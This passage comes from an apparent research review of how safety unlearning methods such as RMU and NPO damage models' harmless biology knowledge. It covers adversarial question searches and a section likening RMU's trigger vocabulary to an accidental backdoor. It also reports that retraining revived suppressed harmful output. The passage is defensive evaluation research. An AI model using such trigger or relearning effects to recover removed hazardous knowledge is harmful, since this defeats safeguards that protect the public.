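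This would also explain the low WMDP scores better than Rinberg and colleagues' suggestion that models unlearn only the exact items used in training. Li and colleagues kept the WMDP questions out of training. If the released models followed their recipe, the forgetting must have spread from the training papers to the questions, and it would spread most easily to questions at the same technical level as the papers.

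Question style can't be the whole explanation, at least for RMU on Zephyr. RMU reduced Zephyr's accuracy to the level of guessing on MMLU's virology questions, which are introductory, use plain textbook wording and weren't written to imitate WMDP.

#### What counts as a neighbour

Some of the articles that RippleBench places nearest its target aren't about biology. The seven closest to the 2001 anthrax attacks include articles on the 1995 bombings in France and a data leak at the genetic-testing company 23andMe. Unlearning biology should have little effect on what a model knows about either. Such articles raise the average accuracy near the target and can hide a large loss on the articles about microbes. The boundary questions in biology don't include unrelated topics like these.

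This would fit the MMLU result. Virology performance could collapse while the average over a mixed neighbourhood fell only moderately, much as a large drop in one subject has little effect on MMLU's overall score. Splitting the nearest articles into biology and non-biology would show how much of the gap comes from this mixing.

#### Difficulty

The original models scored almost perfectly on the boundary questions. This is evidence against the explanation that accuracy falls more on those questions because they are harder and unlearning destroys a model's least secure knowledge first.

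High starting scores leave more room to fall. If two sets of questions each lose half of their accuracy above the 25% expected by chance, a score of 100% drops by 37.5 points to 62.5%, while a score of 70% drops by 22.5 points to 47.5%. Raw accuracy would then make the boundary questions look worse hit even though the proportional loss was the same. But this can't explain why the models lose so much more on WMDP than on its nearest neighbours, because WMDP scores also start well below 100%, at about 69% for Llama.

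Some RippleBench questions may also be answerable from their wording or from general knowledge, as the crowd workers' score of 65% suggests. A model could lose its knowledge of virology and still answer those correctly. But the boundary questions may be answerable in the same way, and the unlearned models still failed about half of them or more in most cases.

#### An unbalanced answer key

The correct answers in RippleBench are unevenly distributed. The answer is A for 10.2% of the questions, B for 37.6%, C for 44.1% and D for 8.1%. A model that has lost all its knowledge and always answers C would therefore score 44%, rather than the 25% it would score if the answers were evenly distributed.

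Rinberg and colleagues say that this doesn't affect their curves, because the original and unlearned models answer the same questions. That holds only if unlearning doesn't change a model's preference among the answer letters. Suppose the original model scores 70% and the unlearned one knows nothing. The measured loss then depends on which letters the unlearned model picks. It is 45 points if the model guesses evenly and scores 25%, 26 points if it always answers C, and 60 points if it always answers A.

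Some unlearned models probably choose the same answer letter each time, as several of Diamant and colleagues' models seemed to do when other boundary questions came first in the prompt. Doing this doesn't raise a model's score on the boundary questions, but it could add 19 points on RippleBench.

The effect matters most for badly damaged models, and a score well above 44% means the model has kept real knowledge. The preferred letter may also be A or D, in which case RippleBench exaggerates the damage. Shuffling the answer options and rerunning the test would show whether letter preference is distorting the scores, and in which direction.

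#### How much each explanation can carry

Technical level and mixed neighbours seem the most likely causes, because both follow from how the questions were produced and neither requires an assumption about how a model guesses. Difficulty explains the least. The answer key could have distorted some curves considerably, but in an unknown direction.

The two studies also use different methods and settings, which makes them harder to compare. Only RMU and ELM appear in both, and Diamant and colleagues' Llama model with RMU also lost much of its general knowledge. Zephyr with RMU would be the clearest test, because both teams used it and its MMLU score barely fell. It could be given questions on the biology articles nearest to the target, with the answer options shuffled. If it still scored much higher than its 47% on the boundary questions, the most likely reason would be the questions' technical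 level.

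## What happens when the model has to write an answer instead of choosing one?

Most tests of unlearned models are multiple choice and don't require the model to write anything. The test software counts the option to which the model gives the highest probability as its answer, as *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) describes for WMDP. But people who ask a chatbot about viruses need a written answer, so Ko and colleagues asked Zephyr-7B open questions about harmless subjects close to the removed biology. After unlearning with RMU, nearly half of the model's answers got the lowest possible grade.

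### Questions from the edge of the forget set

Ko and colleagues looked for knowledge holes, meaning valid questions that the original model answers well, the unlearned model answers badly and the forget set doesn't answer. To find candidates, they sampled 200 passages from the WMDP biology forget set and had a language model write five questions about terms in each. They instructed it to cover general, safe knowledge, preferably about terms on the boundary between general biology and expert virology. One of these "adjacent" questions, as they call them, asks what cytomegalovirus, a common human virus, is. They then used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to discard questions that were unclear or answerable from a forget-set passage, which left 105 of the 1,000.

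GPT-4o mini also graded the answers from 1 to 10 for qualities such as relevance, accuracy and depth. It received the question and one answer, but no correct answer to compare it with. A grade of 1 usually means the answer is incomplete or gibberish.

| Test | Form of answer | Original Zephyr-7B | After RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent questions, mean grade | Written | 7.85 | 4.50 |
| Adjacent questions, share at lowest grade | Written | 0% | 45.7% |
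| MT-Bench (general chat questions), mean grade | Written | 7.26 | 6.96 |
| MMLU | Multiple choice | 58.5% | 57.4% |
| ARC-easy (school science) | Multiple choice | 81.3% | 81.2% |

On most questions, the unlearned model either broke down or answered about as well as the original model. Its mean grade was 4.50. If 48 of its 105 answers got a 1, the other 57 must have averaged about 7.4, close to the original model's 7.85.

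The answers' accuracy fell from 4.85 to 2.96 on a five-point scale, and their fluency fell from 4.83 to 2.89 on a separate five-point scale. When Ko and colleagues asked the RMU model how virology relates to other sciences such as medicine and molecular biology, it replied with disconnected words, brackets and stray symbols. It did the same when they asked about the limits of the World Health Organization's influenza surveillance.

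### Why did only 105 of 1,000 questions survive?

Ko and colleagues say the filtering removed so many questions because the research papers in the forget set contain a lot of harmless text. When they applied the procedure to a set of plainly harmful requests and replies, 161 of 200 questions remained.

This suggests that the biology forget set is very broad. RMU disturbs the model's activations on an entire passage, including any sentences that only define a common virus or explain how a cell works. The passages could help answer most of the simple questions written from them, so the training targeted that ordinary knowledge too.

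Some of this overlap was inevitable, because a paper that mentions a virus often explains what it is. The filter may also have counted some passages as supporting an answer when they didn't. Ko and colleagues don't report how many questions the filter rejected as unclear.

The 45.7% applies only to the 105 questions that passed the filter, and Ko and colleagues give no grades for the other 895. A biology student would consider many of those just as harmless, and the model may well do worse on them because they are closer to what it was trained to forget. On the other hand, the filter seems to have checked only the 200 sampled passages, while the released RMU model was trained on a larger collection. Other papers in that collection may answer some of the 105 questions, which would then not count as holes.

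### Searching for more failures

Ko and colleagues also looked for failures that keywords wouldn't reveal. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama-2-7B, rewarding it for writing questions that the unlearned model answered badly.

It started from adjacent questions and from questions about general Wikipedia articles. It wrote a new question *q*, the unlearned model gave an answer *r*, and GPT-4o mini judged both. The main part of the reward was

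$$J(q,r) = V(q)\,\big[\,10\,G(r) + (1-G(r))\,c(q,r)\,\big].$$

*V* is 1 for a valid question and 0 for an invalid one, *G* is 1 if the answer is gibberish and 0 otherwise, and *c* runs from 0 to 9, with higher values for worse answers. A nonsensical question therefore received a reward of 0, and a sensible question that produced gibberish received 10. Additional rewards for variety discouraged the model from asking the same thing repeatedly.

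For RMU on Zephyr, Ko and colleagues collected 1,627 questions that had scored the full 10. They filtered out invalid questions and those that overlapped with the forget set, which left 359. They then removed near-duplicates and chose a varied subset of 75.

#### What the 98.7% means

The unlearned model got the lowest grade on 74 of those 75 questions, or 98.7%. The abstracts of both the paper and its NeurIPS conference version, *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, feature this figure prominently. Every question is in the set because the model had already answered it with gibberish, so the figure shows at most that the failures are repeatable, though it is easy to misread as a failure rate.

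We can't calculate a failure rate without the number of questions tried, which Ko and colleagues don't give. They list 50 rounds of training with 128 episodes. If each episode produced one question, the search tried about 6,400 questions, and roughly a quarter earned the full reward. That fraction wouldn't be the failure rate for ordinary users, because the search was being trained to make the model fail.

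The original model, Zephyr, averaged 7.75 on the same questions, and none of its answers got the lowest grade. This result is more informative because the reward didn't depend on the original model, so nothing in the search guaranteed it. The unlearned model failed on questions that Zephyr could answer well before unlearning.

Ko and colleagues call the subjects of the questions "latent" knowledge, meaning that they should extend beyond topics obviously related to the forget set. With RMU, however, the questions were mostly about viral disease, vaccines, diagnosis and viral genetics. With the three other methods they tested, the search also found failures in cooking, folklore and entertainment. RMU's worst damage therefore seems to be concentrated around virology, although a search that easily finds failures there is unlikely to explore other subjects much.

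### Trying to repair the holes

If researchers know which questions a model fails, they could train it to answer them again. Ko and colleagues tried this with LLMU, the older method that performed poorly in the first WMDP tests, rather than with RMU. They also used a different model and forget set.

The experiment used Mistral-7B-Instruct and a forget set of 50 samples on drugs, weapons and banned substances from PKU-SafeRLHF, a general dataset of harmful requests. The retain set was TruthfulQA, 817 questions about common misconceptions. Unlearning continued until GPT-4o judged that none of the model's replies to the harmful requests gave real help.

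Nearly all the damage to adjacent knowledge came while LLMU was removing the last few harmful replies. After 600 steps, 4% of the replies were still harmful, which would be two out of 50, and the mean grade on the adjacent questions was 7.0, barely below the original 7.3. After 740 steps, no reply was harmful, but the mean grade had fallen to 3.4. This is a single run, but it suggests that insisting on a score of exactly zero can greatly increase the damage to adjacent knowledge.

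#### Retraining on the failures

In the first repair experiment, Ko and colleagues retrained the finished LLMU model on the holes they had found. One version used ordinary training on the questions and answers, and the other trained the model to match the original model's predictions.

| Model | Harmful replies | Mean grade on adjacent questions | Mean grade on failures found by a new search |
|---|---|---|---|
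| LLMU, before repair | 0% | 3.45 | 1.13 |
| After ordinary training | 10% | 7.49 | 1.46 |
| After matching the original's predictions | 90% | 7.23 | 2.25 |

Both versions of the retraining restored the grades on adjacent questions, but they used those same questions for training, so this doesn't show that related knowledge came back. Both also revived harmful output. Training the model to match the original revived nearly all of it, even though the retraining used only harmless questions. This fits the view of Barez and colleagues that unlearning often masks knowledge without removing it. Ordinary training revived much less, but a new search still found questions that the model answered with gibberish afterward.

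#### Unlearning again with a better retain set

The second experiment started again from the original model and included known failures in the retain set. Of the set's 817 entries, 600 came from the search, 100 were adjacent questions and 117 came from TruthfulQA. Ko and colleagues unlearned the model, searched for new failures, added a selection of them to the retain set and repeated the process for three rounds. This time the model produced no harmful output, but the mean grade on adjacent questions went from 3.45 to 6.15, then 2.45, then 4.66.

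Ko and colleagues describe an "onion effect", in which repairing one set of failures exposes another. Each new search found failures with a mean grade near 1. Because the search keeps only gibberish, the mean grade would stay near 1 as long as any failures remained, so the experiment doesn't show whether there were fewer of them.

The changes in the adjacent grades may also be chance. When Ko and colleagues ran LLMU three times in a related experiment, the adjacent grades had a standard deviation of about two points. The 600 failures used in the first round provide better evidence. Putting them directly in the retain set raised their mean grade only from 1.11 to 2.25.

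They conclude that developers should predict which knowledge is at risk and protect it beforehand. Su and colleagues designed their predictor for this purpose.

### Does the form of the answer matter, or the subject?

RMU's damage to Zephyr barely showed on MT-Bench, which requires written answers. It showed clearly on MMLU's virology questions and the boundary questions, which are multiple choice. For this model, detecting the damage depended more on the subject of the questions than on whether they required written answers.

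For methods that lower the probability of the forget-set text, the form of the answer matters much more. These are Ko and colleagues' results for Mistral-7B-Instruct:

| Method | Mean grade on adjacent questions | Share at lowest grade after | MT-Bench | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 7.26 → 3.45 | 38.5% | 6.70 → 5.08 | 53.5 → 51.2 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain-set term | 7.26 → 2.26 | 75.2% | 6.70 → 5.49 | 53.5 → 51.6 |
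| NPO with a retain-set term | 7.26 → 3.66 | 31.7% | 6.70 → 6.04 | 53.5 → 53.6 |

NPO left the model's MMLU score unchanged, but its general chat answers got worse and nearly a third of its answers on adjacent topics collapsed.

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, found a more extreme case when they removed WMDP biology from Qwen2.5-14B. The model scored 72% on MMLU after NPO and 76% after RMU. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that require a written solution, the RMU version scored 90% and the NPO version scored zero. The two versions would seem about equally useful from their MMLU scores alone.

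They looked for the cause in the scores that Llama-3-8B-Instruct gives to possible next words. NPO had lowered the scores of the letters A, B, C and D together, far below those of the malformed text that the model would have written. A multiple-choice test still counts the highest-scoring of the four letters as the model's answer, however unlikely the model is to write any of them. RMU left the scores closer to the original and mainly changed the order of the letters.

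Gibberish can also make unlearning look more thorough than it is. Fan and colleagues had the Llama model write answers to the WMDP biology questions and measured the share that contained the correct answer. It fell from 70% to 16% with RMU and to 2% with NPO, although the two unlearned models scored about the same on multiple choice. NPO's lower figure is weak evidence that it removed more knowledge, because a model that can't write a sentence will fail any written test.

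#### Failures that depend on words or format

Written tests can also reveal failures that have little to do with the removed subject. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) removed facts about the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They asked which letter is the first to appear twice in the word "Challenger", and the version unlearned with RMU repeated the word "Answer". Its accuracy fell only from 86% to 84% on general knowledge, but from 70% to 56% on questions that used words from the forget set in other contexts.

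An unlearned model can do badly on a harmless task just because the answer calls for the same format as the harmful replies it was trained to forget. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied LLaVA-1.5-7B, which answers questions about images. The researchers took patterns from the harmful replies in the forget set, such as step-by-step instructions, and wrote harmless tasks that called for the same patterns. On these tasks, RMU reduced the graded quality of the model's answers by more than 79%, while the model's scores on standard image tests fell only modestly.

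Some kinds of unlearning cause smaller changes. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) compared Llama-2-7B with a version that had unlearned the Harry Potter books. They used a language model to propose differences between the two models' written answers, then tested whether each difference held up on new answers. They found almost no differences in answers about values or common misconceptions. The unlearned model was slightly vaguer and less accurate when completing texts about real people and other entities.

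#### Shortcuts in multiple choice

Multiple-choice questions have the opposite weakness, because a model can sometimes pick the right option without knowing the subject. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that the longest option is correct in 42% of the WMDP biology questions. The paper also tested Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, which answered 172 of the questions correctly in every order of the options. It still got 39 of these right in every order when the question was left out. An unlearned model that can still use such clues will appear to know more than it does.

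Multiple-choice questions can test knowledge separately from the ability to write. A model that produces gibberish about virology may still retain the facts, and its choice among four options can reveal some of them. Asking the same questions in both multiple-choice and written-answer form would show whether a model has lost the knowledge, the ability to express it, or both.

### How far can a machine's grades be trusted?

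Ko and colleagues took their grading prompt from the 2023 study that introduced MT-Bench. In that study, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time about which of two chatbot answers was better, according to *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026). That is an easier task than judging whether an answer about virology is correct.

Medicine is probably the closest field with good comparisons. For *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), medical experts and a language model marked the same written answers. Their agreement was 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the model often missed errors of context. On complex medical reasoning, *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found agreement between models and doctors of 0.47 to 0.71. Doctors agreed with each other only slightly better, at 0.57 to 0.73, so some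 of the disagreement comes from the difficulty of the questions. (These scores use a different measure from the Polish ones.)

A bigger problem arises when graders have no correct answer to compare against. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that their grades agree poorly with human marking. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that these graders tend to give wrong answers too much credit.

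Despite this weakness, the finding that 45.7% of the RMU model's answers got the lowest grade is fairly reliable, because GPT-4o mini is very unlikely to mistake a string of symbols for a good answer. The grades for the other 57 answers, which average about 7.4, are less certain. If some of those answers were fluent but wrong, the grades understate the damage.

Ko and colleagues checked their grading with three OpenAI models, but only for LLMU. Scores from all three fell by about two points on the adjacent questions. One grader's quirks are therefore unlikely to explain the drop, but graders from the same company may share mistakes. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) notes that a grader can be highly consistent and still disagree with people.

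The check also relies on only three unlearned models, which differed widely. Ko and colleagues report a statistically significant drop, with *p*-values of about 0.016, but those values match a calculation that treats the models' nine sets of answers as independent. If each model were counted once, the drop would not be significant.

The RMU result comes from one released model and one grader. With 105 questions, the share of answers at the lowest grade could plausibly be from 36% to 55%. A virologist could mark every answer by hand in a set this small, which would also show how many of the fluent answers are correct.

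## Why do harmless questions fail after unlearning?

A model that answers a virology question with stray symbols may have lost its knowledge of virology, or it may still have that knowledge but break down because the question contains certain words. Lost knowledge should cause failures only on questions that need it, while a reaction to certain words should also cause failures on anatomy or algebra questions once someone adds the name of a virus. Models unlearned with RMU do fail such questions, and the method's formula helps explain why.

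### What RMU changes inside the model

RMU works on the activations *h* at one layer of the model, where each token (a word or piece of a word) has its own list of numbers. Li and colleagues define the forget loss as

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in F}\Big[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x}\big\|h_{\theta'}(t) - c\,u\big\|^2\Big],$$

where *x* is a passage from the forget set *F*, *t* is a token in it and θ′ is the model being unlearned. The direction *u* is random but stays fixed during training, and the number *c* sets how long the target vector is. The loss is smallest when every token in every forget-set passage has the same activations, *cu*, whatever the token means.

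The retain loss compares the model with the original, θ, on passages from the retain set *R*:

$$L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in R}\Big[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x}\big\|h_{\theta'}(t) - h_{\theta}(t)\big\|^2\Big].$$

The retain loss is smallest when the activations on retain-set text haven't changed. RMU minimizes *L*<sub>forget</sub> + α*L*<sub>retain</sub>, where α sets how much the retain loss counts. It adjusts weights only in the chosen layer and the two before it.

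Li and colleagues used different settings for each model. The last two columns give MMLU scores, in percent, before and after RMU. Mixtral-8x7B is an open model from Mistral AI.

| Model | Layer | *c* | α | Virology | Computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 7 | 6.5 | 1,200 | 52.4 → 25.9 | 65.0 → 45.0 |
| Yi-34B | 15 | 300 | 350 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 84.0 → 46.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7 | 300 | 1,600 | 50.0 → 34.3 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

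Mixtral kept the most virology and had the highest α, but the three models differ in too many ways to credit that setting.

The direction *u* can be random because it matters little. Li and colleagues found that CUT, their earlier method, worked by making activations larger, not by steering them in a "novice" direction. Their experiments suggest that later layers have trouble processing the enlarged activations. In Yi-34B, activations on hazardous text rose sharply after about 200 training steps.

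After RMU, Yi-34B's activations on general biology papers stayed close to their original values, even though the training didn't use those papers. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that RMU preserves harmless knowledge. But those papers avoid the topics of the hazardous questions, so the check left out the texts most like a virology course. Consistent with this, the model's college biology score fell only from 88.9% to 84.0%, while its virology score fell to the level of guessing.

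### Why Wikitext doesn't protect a virology lecture

The forget loss trains the model to change its activations on texts such as a research paper on making a virus more dangerous, while the retain loss trains it to keep them the same on texts such as a Wikipedia article about a football club. A lecture on how viruses enter cells is in neither the forget set nor the retain set, so neither loss penalizes the model for changing its activations on the lecture.

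During unlearning, a model can lower both losses by using any feature that separates the forget set from Wikitext, the retain set. That feature could be "technical writing about viruses", which also describes a harmless virology lecture. The finer distinction between the lecture and a dangerous paper wouldn't lower either loss further, so the model has no incentive to learn it. If the retain set included ordinary virology, learning that distinction would help lower the loss.

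The forget loss also applies to every token of a research paper, including ordinary words such as "the" and background sentences that could have come from the lecture. Since "the" also appears throughout Wikitext, the model can satisfy both losses only by disturbing the activations of "the" when virology terms come before it and leaving them alone otherwise. A model trained this way could easily learn to disturb whatever follows such terms, on any subject.

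### How large must the disturbance be?

The size of the disturbance depends on *c*, and the value of *c* that works depends on the layer. In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues kept *c* at 6.5 and applied RMU to Zephyr-7B at each layer from 3 to 31. RMU worked at layers 3 to 10 and failed at layers 11 to 31.

In the early layers, the activations on hazardous text started shorter than 6.5 and grew towards that length during training. In the later layers, they were already longer than 6.5, training left their length unchanged, and the forget loss never converged. The researchers also found that later layers react less to added noise, so disrupting them takes a larger disturbance.

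Their remedy, Adaptive RMU, replaces *c* with a multiple of the original activations' length, so the target becomes

$$\beta\,\|h_{\theta}(x)\|\,u .$$

With β set to 5, adaptive RMU makes the target five times as long as the original activations. The method worked at most layers. At layer 7, it lowered Zephyr's WMDP biology score to 23.7%, compared with 28.8% for ordinary RMU, but overall MMLU was also lower, at 55.0% against 56.8%. Similarly, raising *c* in ordinary RMU removed more hazardous knowledge but also more general knowledge.

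With *c* at 5 or 10, activations on hazardous text pointed almost exactly along *u*, so the later layers received nearly the same input whatever the passage was about. Dang, Pham and colleagues argue that the next word therefore hardly depends on the words before it, and that the model's scores for possible next words become erratic. To test this, they had Zephyr write 30 tokens in reply to each of 3,260 WMDP questions. The RMU version generally gave its chosen tokens lower scores than the original did, which they interpret as lower confidence.

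This would explain the incoherent written answers. It may also explain why several unlearned models seemed to give the same letter to every multiple-choice question. If the later layers get the same input each time, they will produce the same output.

### What happens when a harmless question contains one hazardous term?

The clearest test of the vocabulary explanation uses questions unrelated to the removed subject. In *Position*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) replaced only one wrong option, chosen at random, in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", the virus that causes COVID-19. The term is common in the WMDP forget set. They dropped 265 questions containing "EXCEPT" or "NOT" because the new option might have been right.

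The original Zephyr-7B generally did better on the altered questions, presumably because an irrelevant option is easy to rule out. The RMU version lost 28 points on MMLU overall, falling to near chance, and nearly 30 points in college biology. A variant of RMU with adversarial training scored below chance in every category tested.

Li and colleagues had found that Zephyr kept most of its college biology score after RMU. The altered biology questions require the same knowledge, so the model still had much of it, but a single irrelevant term stopped the model from using it.

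Two later studies repeated the test with more methods. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, used the same term, although their sample prompt has "SARS-CoV-19", which isn't the name of any virus. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), in *BLUR*, drew terms at random from a list of common forget-set vocabulary. One of their algebra questions, for example, offers "Mpro", a coronavirus enzyme, as a possible answer. These are the MMLU scores for Zephyr-7B, in percent:

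| Method | Dang, Hoang and colleagues: normal | Altered | Hu and colleagues: normal | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 58.4 | 59.8 | – | – |
| RMU | 56.8 | 47.3 | 61.0 | 49.7 |
| Adaptive RMU | 56.7 | 43.3 | – | – |
| Gradient ascent | – | – | 57.8 | 58.5 |
| NPO | – | – | 57.5 | 56.8 |
| NPO with a KL retain term | 55.8 | 29.4 | 57.6 | 59.5 |
| NPO with an MSE retain term | 56.2 | 43.2 | – | – |
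| SCRUB | – | – | 59.6 | 60.2 |

(KL and MSE are two ways of measuring how far the model's predictions on the retain set have moved from the original's.)

Models unlearned with RMU lost accuracy in all three studies, though much less in the later two. The choice of term may explain part of the difference. Dang, Hoang and colleagues found that terms closer in meaning to their source documents in the forget set did more harm, and a random term from a long list will often be less typical of such documents than "SARS-CoV-2".

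The two later studies disagree about NPO. Hu and colleagues found that forget-set terms barely affected it. They suggest this is because NPO makes those terms improbable, so the model is even less likely to choose an option containing one. But in the other study, NPO with a KL retain term lost 26 points, far more than RMU. That model averaged 27% on the WMDP biology and cyber questions, so it had clearly forgotten its target. Hu and colleagues measured forgetting by how much the written answers changed, so their NPO models may have forgotten less by the multiple-choice measure. The retain term also matters, since NPO with an MSE retain term lost only half as much. NPO's sensitivity to forget-set terms seems to depend on how researchers run it.

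#### Longer phrases do more harm

Dang, Hoang and colleagues also replaced wrong options with whole phrases from the forget set. Zephyr with RMU scored 57.0% on normal MMLU questions in this experiment.

| Length of inserted phrase | MMLU score after RMU (%) | Share of above-chance accuracy lost (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 52.7 | 13 |
| 4 tokens | 48.3 | 27 |
| 8 tokens | 44.6 | 39 |
| 16 tokens | 41.8 | 48 |

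A 16-token phrase in one wrong option thus removed nearly half of the model's above-chance accuracy across all subjects. An ordinary virology question has such vocabulary in the question itself and often in all four options, so vocabulary alone could plausibly reduce accuracy on those questions to guessing. However, the comparison doesn't include the original model's scores on the same altered questions, so long and strange options may account for part of the decline.

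#### Unlearning as an accidental backdoor

Dang, Hoang and colleagues compare the effect to a backdoor, a flaw that makes a model misbehave whenever a certain trigger appears. Attackers plant it by training the model on examples that pair the trigger with the behaviour they want. RMU pairs forget-set words with disturbed activations, which unintentionally turns those words into triggers.

If the comparison holds, models trained with a larger *c* should do worse on altered questions, because a larger *c* means a stronger disturbance. The researchers tried a range of values and found that accuracy on those questions tended to fall as *c* rose.

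They extend the argument to NPO by showing mathematically that small random disturbances to the activations usually raise a model's error on the forget set, which is also NPO's aim. This doesn't establish the reverse, that raising the error amounts to disturbing the activations at random. Their measurements offer some support for the extension, because a middle layer became less sensitive to added noise under both kinds of method.

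### Two questions in one prompt

A real question can involve both hazardous and harmless knowledge. Hu and colleagues give the example "Is Botox (botulinum toxin) an appropriate treatment for migraines?" A doctor might well ask this, but botulinum toxin can also be used as a weapon.

To test mixed prompts on a larger scale, the researchers rewrote WMDP biology and chemistry questions without the answer options. They joined each one to a random question from a set of 713 on seven college subjects, including astronomy, mathematics and sociology. They measured how much of the original Zephyr's answer to the college question reappeared, in the same order, in the unlearned model's answer. A score of 1 means all of it reappeared. They also used the original model to calculate the perplexity of each answer, which is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability.

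| Method | Overlap, college question alone | Overlap, both questions | Perplexity, college question alone | Perplexity, both questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.23 | 0.06 | 108 | 574 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 0.29 | 0.08 | 69 | 141 |
| NPO | 0.19 | 0.06 | 101 | 274 |
| NPO with a retain term | 0.20 | 0.03 | 447 | 937 |
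| SCRUB | 0.33 | 0.10 | 2.4 | 6.0 |

The overlap fell by more than two-thirds with every method, but the original model has no score for comparison. In a published example, even the original model worded its answer about Euler's theorem differently when the prompt also contained a biology question, so some of the fall comes from adding the second question.

Adding the hazardous question raised perplexity by about half for the original model, which serves as the baseline. Perplexity at least doubled for every unlearned model tested, and rose fivefold for gradient ascent. The hazardous question therefore makes the unlearned models' answers worse. The test didn't include RMU.

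### Why do gradient ascent and NPO cause broader damage?

The answers to the college questions were poor even when the questions were asked alone, which trigger words can't explain. Questions about astronomy or sociology contain little or no forget-set vocabulary, yet the answers had a perplexity above 100 after gradient ascent or NPO. When Hu and colleagues asked about Euler's theorem on its own, the model unlearned with gradient ascent and a retain term gave a recognisable statement with nonsense symbols scattered through it.

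The formulas suggest a reason. If *p*(*x*) is the probability that a model gives to a forget-set text *x*, NPO minimizes

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in F}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(-\beta \log \frac{p_{\theta'}(x)}{p_{\theta}(x)}\Big)\Big],$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Here β controls how soon the updates shrink, and as it approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. The loss falls whenever the text becomes less probable, for whatever reason. A research paper on viruses consists largely of ordinary words and grammar, so a model can lower its probability by getting worse at writing English. Only the retain term discourages this.

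The older method LLMU, which also uses gradient ascent, shows how far such damage can spread. These are the shares of above-chance accuracy that Zephyr-7B lost in Li and colleagues' later tests, in percent:

| Test | LLMU | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 11 | 84 |
| Virology | 55 | 97 |
| Computer security | 30 | 50 |
| College biology | 32 | 11 |
| All of MMLU | 40 | 3 |

LLMU lowered the overall MMLU score by a larger percentage than the computer security score, while RMU did the opposite. LLMU also lowered Zephyr's MT-Bench score for general conversation from 7.33 to 1.00, the lowest possible.

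Plain gradient ascent can also look robust because it has already made answers to harmless questions much worse, leaving less room for further decline. In Hu and colleagues' tests on TOFU's invented authors, adding a forget-set question lowered the overlap only from 0.32 to 0.31 after plain gradient ascent, but from 0.59 to 0.38 after gradient ascent with a retain term. Thaker and colleagues had seen the same pattern earlier.

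NPO doesn't always cause broad damage, though. When Dang, Hoang and colleagues combined it with a KL retain term, Zephyr still solved 40.1% of the GSM8K mathematics problems with eight worked examples in the prompt, compared with 42.2% for the original model. With the same combination, Mistral-7B scored 56.5% on MMLU but only 32.6% in college biology. With the right settings, a retain term can evidently protect general abilities under NPO while biology scores still collapse, as they do under RMU with the same retain set, Wikitext.

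### Which losses does each explanation account for?

Trigger vocabulary best explains why RMU models fail questions that don't require the removed knowledge. This explanation applies to the altered MMLU questions and probably also to the history and law questions that models failed after hazardous biology came up earlier in the conversation. Broad damage to the model's writing and general knowledge better explains the failures after gradient ascent, LLMU and some NPO runs, because those models give poor answers even to questions with no related vocabulary.

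The cause of RMU's virology losses is harder to identify. The vocabulary is probably a large part of it, but the experiments don't show that the knowledge behind those questions is intact. Testing that would require asking about virology without using its vocabulary, which is hard, and none of these studies tried it. Li and colleagues themselves suggest that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", because it changes only three layers. Researchers have also recovered part of the performance lost to unlearning, which suggests that the methods suppress at least some knowledge without erasing it.

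A change to the training gives further evidence about the cause. Dang, Hoang and colleagues added small random noise to the original model's activations on retain-set text, which serve as the target for the retain loss. This was meant to make the unlearned model less sensitive to disturbances such as those that trigger words cause. These are the results for RMU on Llama-3-8B, in percent:

| Test | RMU | RMU with noise |
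|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology and cyber, average | 31.4 | 34.6 |
| All of MMLU | 60.3 | 60.2 |
| MMLU with "SARS-CoV-2" inserted | 34.4 | 47.3 |
| College biology | 34.7 | 60.4 |
| Computer security | 29.0 | 33.0 |

The two columns come from separate unlearning runs, so the second model's higher college biology score doesn't prove that the first model still had the knowledge. But most of the first model's loss in college biology was unnecessary, because the second model scored only about 3 points higher on the hazardous questions.

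The computer security score rose by only 4 points, which could be due to chance because the test had just 100 questions. Either the noise was too weak to counter the triggers in those questions, or RMU had damaged Llama's knowledge of the subject in some other way.

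## What has been measured in medicine and chemistry?

Researchers have measured much less in medicine and chemistry than in virology or computer security. Only one study of hazardous-biology unlearning seems to report a separate score for a medical subject other than virology. No study of hazardous-chemistry unlearning seems to report a score for ordinary chemistry.

### College medicine after biology unlearning

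The medical scores come from Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, who wanted to know whether a language model could write a forget set in place of experts. They removed hazardous biology from Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct using RMU, ELM and Representation Rerouting (RR), with Wikitext as the retain set. They compared four forget sets:

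- the research papers that Li and colleagues had collected for WMDP
- textbook sentences that GPT-4o mini wrote for four levels of reader, from elementary school to PhD
- passages that GPT-4o mini picked out of two large collections of training text
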